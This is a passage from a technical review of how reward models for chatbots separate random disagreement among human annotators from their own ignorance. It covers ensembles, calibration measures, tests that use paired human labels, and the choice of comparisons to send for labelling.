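Agreement between members can be equally misleading. Suppose each member's score contains an error shared by all members, typically of size 0.5, and an individual error, typically of size 0.2. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be about 0.2, but the average of five members will typically be off by about 0.51. Adding members reduces the effect of the individual errors but not of the shared one.

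Yang and colleagues also combine several Laplace models and assume that their errors are independent. Under this assumption, the average of five models with a variance of 1 each has a variance of 0.2. If the models share an error, this variance is too small.

Gleave and Irving found early evidence that ensembles of reward models measure ignorance poorly. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset of summaries and treated its predictions as the true choice probabilities. They then drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. Because they knew exactly how random the labels were, any gap between an ensemble's prediction and the true probability was error.

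The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated against human labels, but disagreement between members only weakly predicted error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even a perfect estimate of ignorance would not give a correlation of 1, since a prediction with a wide range can happen to be right. Still, the ensembles were often confident in wrong predictions. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained language model, but did not test this by training several.

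Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. At the largest size, for example, they averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

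When one reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, other reward models built on the same pretrained model also scored the winner highly, while those built on different pretrained models scored it significantly lower. On summaries and chatbot responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from sixteen candidates more than half the time. The gap remained in larger models. An ensemble of reward models built on one pretrained model would have missed much of this disagreement.

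Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average score of five such members, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of the responses in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty on text far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and that dropout may have the same weakness.

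In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and ranked one-word answers by the scores the models gave them. Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based ones gave more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom.

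They then trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same comparisons. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from both. Single words are a limited test, but the result suggests that several adapters on Gemma could agree about a sentimental retirement card because of Gemma's pretraining rather than the labels.

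Small heads offer even less variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches nine extra heads to a partly trained reward model and describes this as simulating ten independent models. But the heads share everything the language model learned before the split, including its mistakes.

Mixing different base models should expose more errors, though not all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of benchmarks, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. The study did not cover reward models, but reward models start from language models and may well inherit the pattern. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*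 (2026) argues that low disagreement is evidence of an ensemble's consistency but not of its correctness.

### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* is the most systematic comparison of these methods so far. It trained all four on the same data:

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small neural networks on a frozen embedding | 32 billion parameters |
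| Ensemble of adapters | 8 adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random patterns in a chatbot trained on comparisons | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace formula on a frozen embedding | 32 billion |

The researchers used three training sets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; a Skywork dataset, with 77,000; and the data for the Tulu 3 chatbot, with 273,000. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models or Skywork-Reward-V2 models of up to 8 billion parameters, which Skywork had already tuned to predict rewards using about 26 million comparisons. They used UltraFeedback to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested every model on RewardBench.

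Their ranking score counts a prediction as confident if the score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. This is the same as saying that the range for the choice probability excludes 50 per cent. If T predictions are correct and F are wrong, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them, then

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

The score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. The factor of 0.2 is a compromise between 0, which would leave overall accuracy out of the score, and 1, which would score an unconfident mistake the same as an unconfident success.

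*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways. The expected calibration error groups comparisons by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed share of choices. The expected bound calibration error groups them by upper bound and counts only how far the observed share exceeds that bound. Lower bounds need no separate measure, because a lower bound for A over B is an upper bound for B over A.

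The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that use a frozen embedding did much better with the Skywork reward models than with the general Qwen models, where they did worse than adapters and dropout. This makes sense, because a head can't separate two cards if the embedding represents them almost identically. The researchers conclude that most earlier studies, which started from general language models, could have got better results by starting from a model tuned for rewards.

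Part of this benefit presumably comes from better knowledge of preferences, since the Skywork models had already learned from far more comparisons than any of the three training sets contained. The uncertainty formula for a frozen embedding accounts for neither those comparisons nor any errors they may have left in the embedding.

Increasing model size helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was reasonable in most cases, with the calibration error usually below 0.10 and the bound error usually below 0.04. However, the bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest Qwen model. Smaller models predicted more probabilities close to 50 per cent, some of which probably reflect ignorance rather than split opinion.

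### Why one recorded preference is not enough

RewardBench records one preferred response for each comparison, so the ranking score can penalise a model for correctly predicting that people disagree. Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons, and each recorded preference comes from one random person. On half of the comparisons, 95 per cent of people prefer the same response, and on the rest, 65 per cent do. Two models always predict the response most people prefer, so each is right on about 800. The model that has learned people's preferences well gives narrow ranges around the true probabilities, while the one that has learned less gives the 65 per cent pairs a range of 40 to 85 per cent.

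| | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed model | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Less informed model | 475 | 25 | 0.50 |

The less informed model scores higher because its wide ranges fall on the comparisons where people disagree. One label per comparison is not enough to show that these ranges reflect disagreement rather than a lack of data.

The bound error has a related weakness. If a model gives many pairs an upper bound of 70 per cent, but the true probability is 100 per cent for half of them and 20 per cent for the other half, the observed share is 60 per cent. The bound error is then zero, even though the bound is wrong for half of the pairs. A model can also get a bound error of zero by giving every pair a range of 0 to 100 per cent, which is why *RewardUQ* also needs the ranking score.

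*RewardUQ* treats the ranges as ignorance because it assumes each response has one fixed true score. Its appendix shows that if the scores themselves are random, averaging over that randomness flattens the Bradley–Terry curve, and every prediction approaches 50 per cent as the randomness grows.

The choice between these assumptions changes what we call the spread in an existing ensemble's scores, but not the scores themselves. If no single set of scores fits people's preferences, the ensemble members may approximate those preferences in different ways, and the spread then overstates what more data could fix. The members may instead all make the same error, which the spread doesn't show.

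### Confidence intervals when annotators differ

Statisticians have derived confidence intervals that allow for some differences between annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x)(r_A − r_B))),

where x describes the annotator's traits, such as age and education, and s(x) is a scale that the paper calls rationality. An annotator with a high scale nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. One with a scale of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to pick the worse response. The rewards r_A and r_B are the same for everyone.

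Both the reward and the scale are weighted sums of known features. The method alternates between improving the reward weights and improving the scale weights. With φ for a response's features and n for the number of comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for its reward is

r ± 1.96 √(φᵀ S² φ / n).

This is close to the formula for the Bayesian head, but S², the estimated covariance matrix, also includes the uncertainty from estimating annotators' scales. Leaving out that uncertainty would make the intervals too narrow.

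In simulations, the intervals for the reward contained the true value 92 to 94 per cent of the time with 200 comparisons, about 92 per cent with 400 and about 95 per cent with 600. The reward had only three weights to estimate. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, so the result supports the mathematics but can't show whether the model describes real annotators.

Assuming that everyone shares one reward is restrictive. In the college admissions example, a negative scale would let the model predict that low-income customers choose the Pell Grant information, but it would also imply that they prefer worse answers to every other question. If they agree with everyone else on most questions, their estimated scale will be positive, and the model will predict that they also prefer not to see the grant information. More data would narrow the interval around the estimated reward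 without correcting this error.

Liu, Lu and Sun applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, which has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They estimated higher scales for people aged 55 to 64 and for people somewhat familiar with chatbots than for the baseline groups. They interpret a higher scale as more reliable judgement. It could also mean that a group's tastes are closer to the shared reward, which the model cannot represent separately.

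The intervals for these data are probably too narrow. The formula treats all comparisons as independent, but each annotator supplied about 28 on average, and the researchers built them by pairing responses that the annotator had rated. If all of an annotator's comparisons together contained only as much information as a single one, the intervals would need to be about five times as wide. The correct width is somewhere between the current width and that extreme, and the developer could estimate it by resampling whole annotators instead of single comparisons.

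Another step may have the opposite effect, making the interval for the difference between two rewards too wide. In one example, two film reviews score 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. For an annotator with a scale of 1, that means a choice probability between 24 and 77 per cent. The calculation adds the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that different chatbots wrote the reviews. But both scores depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated and largely cancel when the reviews have similar features. Applying the formula to the difference between the two sets of features, as for the Bayesian head, would account for this.

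## Testing whether the separation worked

The methods described so far output one number for choice randomness and another for model ignorance, but either number can be wrong. As an easy first check, a developer can change the training data in a known way, retrain the model, and see whether the number that should change does. Such checks catch serious faults but can miss errors that all members of an ensemble share. Catching those errors requires a sample of comparisons that two people have each labelled.

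### Adding training data

The developer trains the reward model on a tenth, a third and all of the data, and tests each version on the same comparisons. Estimated ignorance should fall as the data grow, while estimated randomness should level off. In the earlier Bayesian head example, 400 evenly split labels on pairs that differed in humour gave a range of 45 to 55 per cent for a new pair of this kind. With 4,000 labels, the range would narrow to 48 to 52 per cent, still centred on an even split. The range for a pair that differed in rhyme would stay at 12 to 88 per cent, because none of the extra labels involves rhyme.

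Estimated randomness may drift early on, when the model still depends heavily on its starting assumptions. If estimated ignorance never falls, either the new data don't cover the test prompts or the spread comes from something else, such as the dropout rate. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which studies such tests, suggests five to ten training runs for each.

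An ensemble can pass this test and still be wrong. Bradley–Terry models trained on the three-way cycle of retirement cards would converge on 50 per cent for each pair, although two thirds of people prefer one card to the other. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the members of an ensemble trained on a very large dataset agree closely on a curve that doesn't fit the data.

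### Flipping labels

Next, the developer swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random share f of the training comparisons. This changes a choice probability of p to

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f.

Flipping a quarter of the labels changes a choice probability of 0.9 to 0.7 and should raise randomness from 0.47 to 0.88 bits. Flipping half makes every pair an even split. Flipping more than half should lower randomness again, because the labels then increasingly favor the reversed preference. The developer knows what fraction of the labels was flipped, so they can check the size of the change as well as its direction.

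The effect on ignorance depends on the scale. The table is for a model that estimates a choice probability of q = 0.9 from n similar labels, with a typical error of √(q(1 − q)/n).

| Similar labels | Share flipped | Randomness (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Typical error in the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0.47 | 0.007 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.007 | 4.6 points |
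| 1,000 | None | 0.47 | 0.0007 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.0007 | 1.4 points |

Flipping makes the choice probability harder to estimate, but an error of a given size also affects entropy less near an even split, so the two effects cancel on the entropy scale. They don't cancel on the variance scale, where ignorance is the square of the typical error and rises in exact proportion to randomness.

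This affects how to read a measure proposed in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026). The paper replaces a growing share of training labels with random ones, then divides the percentage rise in estimated ignorance by the percentage rise in estimated randomness. It treats a ratio of 0 as perfect separation and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. In the table's example, correct estimates give a ratio of 0 when uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits, but 1 when it is measured as variance. A developer who uses these thresholds should therefore measure uncertainty as entropy, as the paper does.

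Estimated ignorance can also be too low where labels are noisy. *Measuring Orthogonality* shows this with a small dropout network and artificial data whose labels are much noisier on one side than on the other. The entropy formula probably contributes, because it caps the total for a two-way choice at 1 bit. If the estimated randomness is 0.9 bits, at most 0.1 bits remain for ignorance, however little data the model has.

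Flipping labels everywhere also imitates human disagreement only crudely, because real disagreement is concentrated in certain comparisons. A harder test is to flip labels on only one topic, such as recipes, and check that estimated randomness rises there and nowhere else.

### Using unfamiliar prompts

For the third test, the developer removes a topic such as poetry from the training data, retrains the model and applies it to that topic. Estimated ignorance should be higher than before the removal. Estimated randomness should ideally stay the same, since people disagree about poems as much as before, but a model trained without poetry has little basis for estimating how much they disagree.

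A method can pass the test by recognising only one kind of unfamiliarity. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well methods distinguish ordinary photographs from artificially corrupted ones. The best method was the only one that had trained on these corruptions at the strength tested, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions were one level stronger. A developer should therefore withhold several unrelated topics from training and not use any of them to tune the method.

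An uncertainty estimate that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still do poorly on other tests. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares three common tests and finds that the best method depends on the test: detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which examples to label, or choosing when to withhold a prediction. The paper favors measuring how well an estimate identifies regret, the extra loss from using the model's prediction in place of the true probability. This requires more than one label per example.

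### One score that rises in both tests

Sun and colleagues ran the last two tests on their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model, which measures uncertainty by how much the score distributions of different responses overlap. They trained versions of the model with different shares of the labels flipped and averaged the overlap over whole datasets. The average rose until half of the labels were flipped and then fell, as label randomness should. The overlap was also higher on five unfamiliar datasets (two of mathematics problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese) than on ordinary chat data.

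The overlap rises with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it can't distinguish between them, though the researchers conclude that the model recognises both. If the overlap is high for a new retirement card, people may disagree about the card or the model may have been trained on too little verse. In the experiments, the researchers could tell which was responsible only because they knew what they had changed.

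The flipped-label test is also easy to pass with this measure. Suppose every score distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the margins follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For a pair with a choice probability of 0.9, the overlap is 0.55. Flipping a quarter of the labels shrinks the margin and raises the overlap to 0.91, and flipping half raises it to 1. The standard deviations haven't changed, so an ordinary reward model whose margins shrink in the same way would pass too.

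The paper reports that two rival methods, including an ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models, failed to show the rise and fall. But for the ensemble it used the standard deviation of the five scores, which estimates the model's ignorance and shouldn't follow that pattern. A fairer test would have used the average entropy of the members' predictions. The ensemble also failed on unfamiliar data, where its uncertainty was about the same as on chat, and this is stronger evidence against it.

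### Counting disagreements between two people

The stronger test groups comparisons that receive the same prediction and counts how often two people's labels differ. Suppose a reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the first response is preferred in each of 1,000 comparisons, and two randomly chosen annotators label each one. Half of all the labels favour the first response, so the predictions are right on average. The two labels differ on 300 comparisons.

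As explained earlier, two labels on a comparison with choice probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one label. Averaged over the group, randomness is therefore half the disagreement rate, D:

randomness = D/2 = 0.30/2 = 0.15.

Let m be the average choice probability in the group, here 0.5. The average of p(1 − p) equals m minus the average of p², and the variance of p equals the average of p² minus m². Adding the two gives

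average of p(1 − p) + variance of p = m − m² = m(1 − m).

The right-hand side is the total variance, 0.25. The variance of p is the part that comes from giving different comparisons the same prediction, so

ignorance = m(1 − m) − D/2 = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10.

The square root of 0.10 is 0.32, so the true choice probabilities are typically 32 percentage points away from the predicted 50 per cent. For example, half could be 82 per cent and the other half 18 per cent. With 1,000 comparisons, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.007.

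When predictions vary within a group or are wrong on average, a related formula works better. Let g be the prediction for a comparison, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two labels, each 1 for A and 0 for B. Because the labels are independent,

average of (Y₁ − g)(Y₂ − g) = average of (p − g)².

The right-hand side is the model's squared error, which cannot be measured from a single label. With g = 0.5, each agreement contributes 0.25 and each disagreement −0.25, so 700 agreements and 300 disagreements again average 0.10. This version doesn't require grouping comparisons by prediction, so a developer can apply it to a topic, or to all comparisons with a low estimate of ignorance. If that estimate averages 0.02 and the product averages 0.10, the reward model's estimate of its ignorance is too low by a factor of five.

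A developer can also check whether the model distinguishes between comparisons. Suppose its estimates differ across the 1,000 comparisons, and the developer splits them into halves.

| Half of the group | Estimated randomness | Estimated ignorance | Disagreement if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimated ignorance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 40% |
| Higher estimated ignorance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 20% |

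If the labels disagree 30 per cent of the time in both halves, the estimates are right on average but don't help distinguish a divisive comparison from one the model hasn't learned. Each half's rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test would easily detect the difference in the table.

The two labels must be independent. If both come from the same person, consistent differences between people count as ignorance. A position effect also counts as ignorance if both annotators see response A first. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where a developer has one label per example and uses it twice, all of the uncertainty looks like ignorance because the copies never disagree.

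Foglia and colleagues also extend the two-label idea to numerical outputs, which would suit reward models that predict ratings. They measure ignorance as the covariance between two people's ratings of the same response, taken over responses with the same predicted rating. In the earlier example, everyone agreed that half the poems deserved a 5 and the other half a 1, but the model predicted 3 for all of them. Two ratings of one poem always match, so their covariance is 4, equal to the full variance of the ratings. If each person instead gave a 1 or a 5 at random, the covariance would be zero.

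### Predicting one answer after seeing another

Johnson and colleagues build the two-label idea into training. Their model learns to predict a pair of answers from two different people, and it can use the first answer when predicting the second. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

Suppose the model gives response A a 50 per cent chance. If it has learned that people are evenly split, one annotator's choice of A contains no news about the next annotator, and the prediction stays at 50 per cent. If the model hasn't learned which response people favour, that choice is evidence for A and the prediction should rise. The estimate of ignorance is

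v = P(A) × [P(A after seeing A) − P(A)].

If the prediction rises to 70 per cent, v is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. This is the same situation as before, because the second label matches the first 70 per cent of the time.

Training minimises the negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual pair of labels. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, v equals the average squared difference between its prediction and the true probability across inputs it treats alike. This holds even if the model has the wrong form or fits the data poorly, which are the cases where ensembles fail.

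It also gives a confidence interval. For any β, the gap between the choice probability and the prediction exceeds √(v/β) for at most a share β of inputs. If v is 0.001, at least 95 per cent of the choice probabilities lie within 14 percentage points of the prediction. If v is 0.10, the formula gives more than 100 points, so the interval is useless to the developer. For a model with imperfect calibration, the researchers scale v up using the product formula from the previous part and a separate set of paired labels, which contained a million pairs in their illustration.

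Their main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories. With so many labels per photograph, the researchers could measure the true squared error closely. A harder version scrambled the middle of each photograph and added categories to make the labels more random.

| Method | Estimated ignorance | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
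|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Counting all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of ignorance didn't change. Pair prediction's estimate was close in both versions. Overfitting on the small dataset occasionally made it produce negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them.

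### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the test to any number of labels. Their models output a mixture, meaning a list of possible choice probabilities with weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1 with equal weight. An ensemble's predictions also form a mixture. The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the comparisons that receive a given mixture, the true choice probabilities are distributed as the mixture specifies. In this example, half of those comparisons would need a true probability of 0.9 and half a true probability of 0.1.

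They prove that the entropy decomposition of a higher-order calibrated model is right on average. Across the comparisons that receive the same mixture, estimated randomness equals the average true randomness, and estimated ignorance equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. The proof makes no assumptions about how people choose. They also prove the converse, that a model must be higher-order calibrated if its randomness estimates are right on average under every concave measure of uncertainty.

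The guarantee covers only averages over groups. A model that gave every comparison the same mixture would satisfy it if that mixture matched the dataset as a whole, but its estimates could not identify divisive comparisons. It is therefore worth reporting, along with calibration, how much the estimates vary between groups and whether disagreement rates vary with them.

With k labels per comparison, a developer can check only the distribution of vote shares. If a model matches that distribution exactly for two-way choices, the average error in its choice probabilities is at most 1/(2√k). This bound is 35 percentage points with two labels and 10 with 25. Two labels are still enough for a check on the variance scale, as in the test above.

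The paper's bounds require about 65,000 twice-labelled comparisons in each group to guarantee an estimate of 4p(1 − p) to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The bounds are worst-case and cover the whole distribution of votes. Counting disagreements directly gives the same precision with fewer than 400 comparisons.

The paper also describes a way to correct a finished model. The developer groups new comparisons by the model's prediction, collects several labels on each comparison, and replaces the model's mixture with the observed distribution of vote shares. Even a plain Bradley–Terry model could get a valid split this way, with 0.15 for randomness and 0.10 for ignorance whenever it predicts 50 per cent, but every comparison with that prediction would get the same split.

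Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10H, using half of the pictures for the correction and half for testing. The error in their estimates of randomness (measured as entropy) kept falling as the number of labels per picture rose beyond two. Pictures with the highest share of model ignorance tended to show objects that people recognised easily but that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles. Those with the highest share of randomness were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

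### Running the test on a reward model

Nobody seems to have published a test of a reward model that uses pair prediction or higher-order calibration. Ahdritz and colleagues ran their experiments on images, and Johnson and colleagues ran theirs on images, a navigation game and artificial sentences about the digits of π.

The closest work on reward models checks weaker properties. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures ordinary calibration on a popular benchmark and finds that it correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. Ordinary calibration can't distinguish whether a 50 per cent prediction reflects random human choice or the model's ignorance, and neither can the calibration measures in *RewardUQ*. Halpern and colleagues go further by comparing their ensemble's votes with the share of annotators who prefer each response. But a share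 based on n labels has sampling variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share, so they can estimate the ensemble's true error only up to an unknown constant. Multiplying the ensemble's errors against two separate labels for the same comparison removes that constant.

A developer could run the two-label test today, because it averages over many comparisons and needs only two labels on each. Li and colleagues say that most preference datasets have too few annotators per comparison for reliable probabilities, but this test doesn't need a reliable probability for each comparison. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which make six pairs. If the annotators split three to one, three of those pairs disagree.

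The developer should start from the original labels, because leaving out tied votes, as Fang and colleagues did, would distort the test. If every choice probability were 50 per cent, four annotators would split two against two on 37.5 per cent of comparisons. Removing these ties would lower the disagreement rate from 50 to 40 per cent, and the formula would give an ignorance of 0.05 even though the model had none.

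### How often the estimates fail

Common methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty badly in image recognition, where more datasets have many labels per example. Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods and tested most of them on ImageNet. For the twelve that output a spread of predictions, they calculated randomness and ignorance with the usual entropy formula, and the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous pictures were rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for a correlation of no more than 0.45.

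Nearly all the correlations between a method's uncertainty and the disagreement among human annotators were between 0.37 and 0.46. The most promising result came from combining two unrelated methods, a detector of unfamiliar pictures and an ordinary classifier, whose estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 with each other.

The correlation between the two estimates would be a poor test for a reward model, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes. Suppose two members' margins are half a unit above and below the average. If the average is 0, the formula gives 0.96 bits of randomness and 0.04 of ignorance. If the average is 3, it gives 0.29 and 0.01. Both estimates are larger near an even split, so they will correlate across a dataset even if nothing is wrong. Among comparisons with the same average prediction, their correlation is exactly −1, because they add up to the same total.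 Dividing such a group in half and counting disagreements, as above, avoids this problem.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) provides evidence from text data. Its model estimates randomness with a separate output trained on human disagreement, and on one dataset these estimates correlated with that disagreement at 0.79. Removing the output lowered the correlation to 0.36 but left the estimate of ignorance just as good. The paper concludes that disagreement between ensemble members can't replace training on human disagreement.

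*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) studied eight image models on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face images whose emotions up to ten people labeled. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. The models had trained on single labels for CIFAR-10H and majority votes for FER+, so neither training set showed how much people disagreed. Most reward models also train on single labels.

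Their most striking figure is less convincing. On 50.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10H pictures, all eight models chose the same category but the annotators were divided, meaning that at least one of about 51 people disagreed. If each person misclicked 1 per cent of the time, that would happen on 40 per cent of clear pictures. Eight models can also all choose "cat" while each gives it only a 60 per cent chance, and that probability may be correct.

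If disagreement among models measures ignorance, it should be only weakly linked to human disagreement, but the study also treats this weak link as a failure. The low correlations between predictive entropy and human disagreement are better evidence of a problem, because predictive entropy includes the randomness in human choices and should be higher where people disagree.

### Common failures and their signs

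| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One score reacts to both kinds of uncertainty | It rises with flipped labels and with unfamiliar prompts |
| The members of an ensemble share an error | Estimated ignorance falls as data grow, but the product of two labels' errors stays well above it |
| The model reports ignorance as randomness | Two people disagree less often than twice the estimated randomness |
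| The model reports randomness as ignorance | Two people disagree more often than twice the estimated randomness, and estimated ignorance stops falling as relevant data grow |
| The split is right only on average | Among comparisons with the same prediction, disagreement is equally common whether estimated ignorance is high or low |
| The method recognises only one kind of unfamiliar text | Estimated ignorance rises on one withheld topic but not on others |
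| The two labels are not independent | Measured ignorance falls when the developer uses different annotators and randomises the order for each |
| Someone has removed evenly split comparisons | Measured ignorance falls when the developer restores them |

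## Acting on each kind of uncertainty

Once a developer has checked both estimates against pairs of human labels, the developer can use the estimates to decide which labels to buy, how to train the chatbot and how it should answer a user. The table gives a default for each combination.

| | Low model ignorance | High model ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Low choice randomness | People agree, and the model has learned what they prefer. Buy no more labels, train on the score as it stands, and give the preferred answer. | People probably agree, but the model hasn't learned on what. Buy labels here first, lower the score in training until they arrive, and give users a safe answer or refer them to a person. |
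| High choice randomness | People are split, and the model has learned that they are. Buy no more anonymous labels, but find out who prefers what. Don't lower the score automatically. Ask the user, or offer both answers. | People seem split, but the model has little evidence. Buy two labels per comparison from different annotators, lower the score only for the ignorance, and ask the user to choose between safe options. |

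The two cells on the right are hard to tell apart because a model without data can't reliably estimate the randomness in human choices. In both cells, the first step is to collect labels.

### Which comparisons to label

An intuitive rule is to label the comparisons whose predictions are closest to 50 per cent. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on choosing comparisons for labelling, uses a version of this rule as a baseline. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unlabelled comparisons, two equally plausible reward models, and $150 to spend on labels at 50 cents each.

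| Comparisons | The two models' predictions | Average | Information from one label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 on which people are split | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 300 that the models haven't learned | 90% and 20% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 100 with a clear favourite | 95% and 95% | 95% | 0 |

Under the rule, the developer would spend the whole $150 on comparisons where people are split. Both models already predict the split, so the 300 labels wouldn't help the developer choose between the models.

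A better rule ranks comparisons by mutual information, which is the opening section's entropy measure of model ignorance. For the unlearned comparisons it is

H(0.55) − [H(0.9) + H(0.2)] / 2 = 0.993 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits.

This rule would spend all $150 on that group.

Real models are rarely this certain of a split, but the difference can still be large. In the earlier Bayesian head example, the model predicted 50 per cent for two pairs, one differing in humour and the other in rhyme. A label would give about 0.002 bits of information on the humour pair and 0.135 bits on the rhyme pair, roughly 75 times as much.

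Mutual information misses errors that the models share. If both models wrongly predict 50 per cent for a comparison, the mutual information is zero, so the developer never buys the label that would reveal the error. The developer should therefore spend part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons, which are also needed for the two-label test.

### Buying labels in batches

Developers usually buy labels in batches, and the comparisons with the highest mutual information may all reflect the same gap in the training data. If that data contains no verse, the top 300 comparisons could all be pairs of poems, even though the model might learn most of what it needs from the first 30.

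This may be why Gleave and Irving found mutual information no better than random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tried it again with an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. They trained the models on human labels for summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit and news summaries. Plain mutual information again failed to beat random selection on the Reddit data, and only about 70 per cent of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

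Melo and colleagues' solution adds a bonus for prompts whose embeddings are far from those already chosen. It needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to predict choices equally well on Reddit posts, and 68 per cent fewer on news. The reduction on Reddit posts was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They acknowledge that nonsensical prompts may also receive the bonus, because their embeddings may be far from the others.

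### Learning which responses are best

Reducing ignorance everywhere is wasteful if the developer only needs to know which responses are best. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing which two of 100 candidate responses to label.

| Method | Pair it chooses |
|---|---|
| Passive | Two random responses |
| Boltzmann | Responses with high predicted scores, ignoring uncertainty |
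| Infomax | The pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across an ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two randomly chosen ensemble members |

Infomax uses the variance version of the opening section's measure of ignorance. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help to find good responses. Ensemble members may disagree about whether a limerick is poor or terrible, but if none of them ranks it first, double Thompson sampling will hardly ever select it for labeling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000.

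The labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices. Two simulated labels on the same pair agreed about 62 per cent of the time, so the labels contained plenty of randomness. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this randomness mainly to differences between raters, because they think one person would be unlikely to give different answers to the same question. Repeat agreement in the chatbot-memory study was 68 per cent, which suggests that people are less consistent than they assume.

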